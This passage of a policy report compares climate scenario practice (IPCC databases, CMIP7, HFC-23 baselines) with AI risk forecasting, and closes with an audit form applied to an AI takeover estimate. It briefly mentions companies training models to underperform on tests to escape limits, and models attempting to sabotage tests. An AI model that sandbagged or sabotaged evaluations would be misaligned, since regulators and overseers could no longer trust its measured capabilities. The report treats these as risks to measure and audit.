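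These safeguards make choices visible but don't remove them. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility "a subjective judgment". AI forecasters could copy most of the process, using agreed figures for chip supply and research staff as shared inputs. Getting several independent models would be harder, because only a few groups build them and those groups often borrow one another's numbers.

The IPCC uses a much looser process to build the large scenario database behind its reports on cutting emissions. Nappo's *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* explains that the IPCC used to commission scenarios itself but stopped because of concern about it both creating and assessing them. It now accepts any scenario that covers the basic indicators and fits the historical record. For the sixth assessment, researchers submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios and nearly 1,700 passed.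 About 90% of them assumed the middle-of-the-road storyline, and some models supplied far more scenarios than others. Nappo concludes that the average scenario in such a collection has no meaning as a probability. The scenarios also give little information about what a global path would require of a particular country.

This criticism affects the 0.7°C of climate progress cited earlier in this report, which Hausfather and colleagues estimated by starting from the average baseline in the same database. If modellers had submitted more scenarios with the fossil-fuelled storyline, that average and the estimated progress would probably both have been higher, even with no change in the real world.

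Nappo leaves open whether the IPCC should change its process. A central body could require a balanced set of scenarios, but critics might then accuse it of favouring particular policies. Opening the database during submission would let teams fill gaps, but also let them adjust their scenarios to match everyone else's. Agreement between teams is better evidence if they submit without seeing each other's results. A sealed first round of this kind would be useful and easy to run for AI, where a few people know each other's forecasts well.

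### Whether AI scenarios should have probabilities

The CMIP7 designers gave no probabilities for their scenarios, but they expected the highest and lowest to be less likely than those in between. When scenarios come without probabilities, readers may supply their own, as they did with RCP8.5. But giving a precise probability can hide how little the experts agree.

AI researchers could resolve much of this dispute by separating the probability that a scenario happens from the probability of an outcome if it does. Hardly anyone expects all developers to stop safety work at once, so the chance that the specimen baseline comes true is close to zero and isn't useful to readers. They need to know how likely a given outcome would be if developers did stop. Forecasters can estimate that, but nobody can score the estimate because the condition will never hold. By contrast, current measures might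 well continue for another year, so forecasters should give that scenario a probability and publish how accurate their forecasts were.

Estimates from different people should be reported separately. AI Futures Project would judge each company by a weighted average of several assessors' risk estimates, because a legal limit needs a single number. Suppose three assessors with equal weight put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.4% and 3%. The average is 1.2%, so the company exceeds a 1% limit even though two of the three assessors put its risk well below that. A reader who sees only the average would not know that one assessor's estimate put the company over the limit, and that the dispute is about that assessor's reasons.

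### Baselines that change behaviour

The HFC-23 plants that raised production in 2001–2004 did so in response to a baseline that was still being set. AI companies could do the same. Suppose a government announces in 2027 that it will limit each company's capability research to half the compute the company uses for that purpose in 2028. A company that would have used 40 units in 2028 could use 60 instead, raising its limit from 20 to 30. The government can remove this incentive by basing the limit on a year that has already ended when it announces the rule.

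Companies might also try to lower a measurement. AI Futures Project expects that some could train their models to do badly on tests if high scores led to stricter limits, though it thinks auditors with enough access could probably detect this.

Publishing a baseline can make its outcome less likely. If a forecast of frequent cyberattacks persuades banks to repair their software, the attacks may never come. The forecast may still have been right about a world in which banks did nothing new. But its publisher could excuse any failed forecast this way, unless the baseline specified in advance which reactions it left out. Publishing a forecast can also help bring about its outcome, as when a company reads that its rival will automate coding by 2028 and spends more to get there first.

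### A reporting form

Filling in a short form would reveal most of these problems before anyone relied on a result. The example below applies the form to the AI Futures Project's estimate that regulating the pace of development could cut the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%.

| Item | Entry for the pacing estimate | What an auditor would say |
|---|---|---|
| Type of baseline | Development at full speed, with no pacing rule | Accept |
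| Base date | When AI fully automates coding; the team's median dates run from 2027 to 2030 | Reject until someone defines a test for the milestone |
| Measures removed | The pacing rule only; no list of the safety work that continues | Reject |
| Outcome | Irreversible AI takeover | Reject; possible thresholds range from a chief executive unable to shut down a data centre to a billion deaths |
| Horizon | 18 months at full speed; none given with the rule | Reject; the two paths may last for different lengths of time |
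| Treatment of rivals | Three American companies; China doesn't regulate adequately but stays behind | Query; the monthly limit divides all the risk among the three companies and leaves none for Chinese developers |
| Source of the effect size | The proposal's own writers, "for the sake of example" | Reject as evidence |
| Range | None, though the writers call themselves highly uncertain | Reject; ask for bounds |
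| What would prove it wrong | Not stated | Reject |

A page of definitions would specify the base date, the list of safety measures and the outcome. The effect size is much harder to determine. AI Futures Project notes that even METR's risk assessment of AI companies, done with the companies' cooperation, gives no quantitative estimates of risk.

The last row is hard to fill in because a takeover can happen at most once, and researchers can observe only the path the world actually takes. The forecasters could still make a prediction that researchers can test sooner. They expect the rule to work partly by giving safety researchers more time, so they could predict how much a year of safety research would reduce the rate at which models of a fixed capability try to sabotage tests. If the rate hardly changed, the 40% would be harder to defend.
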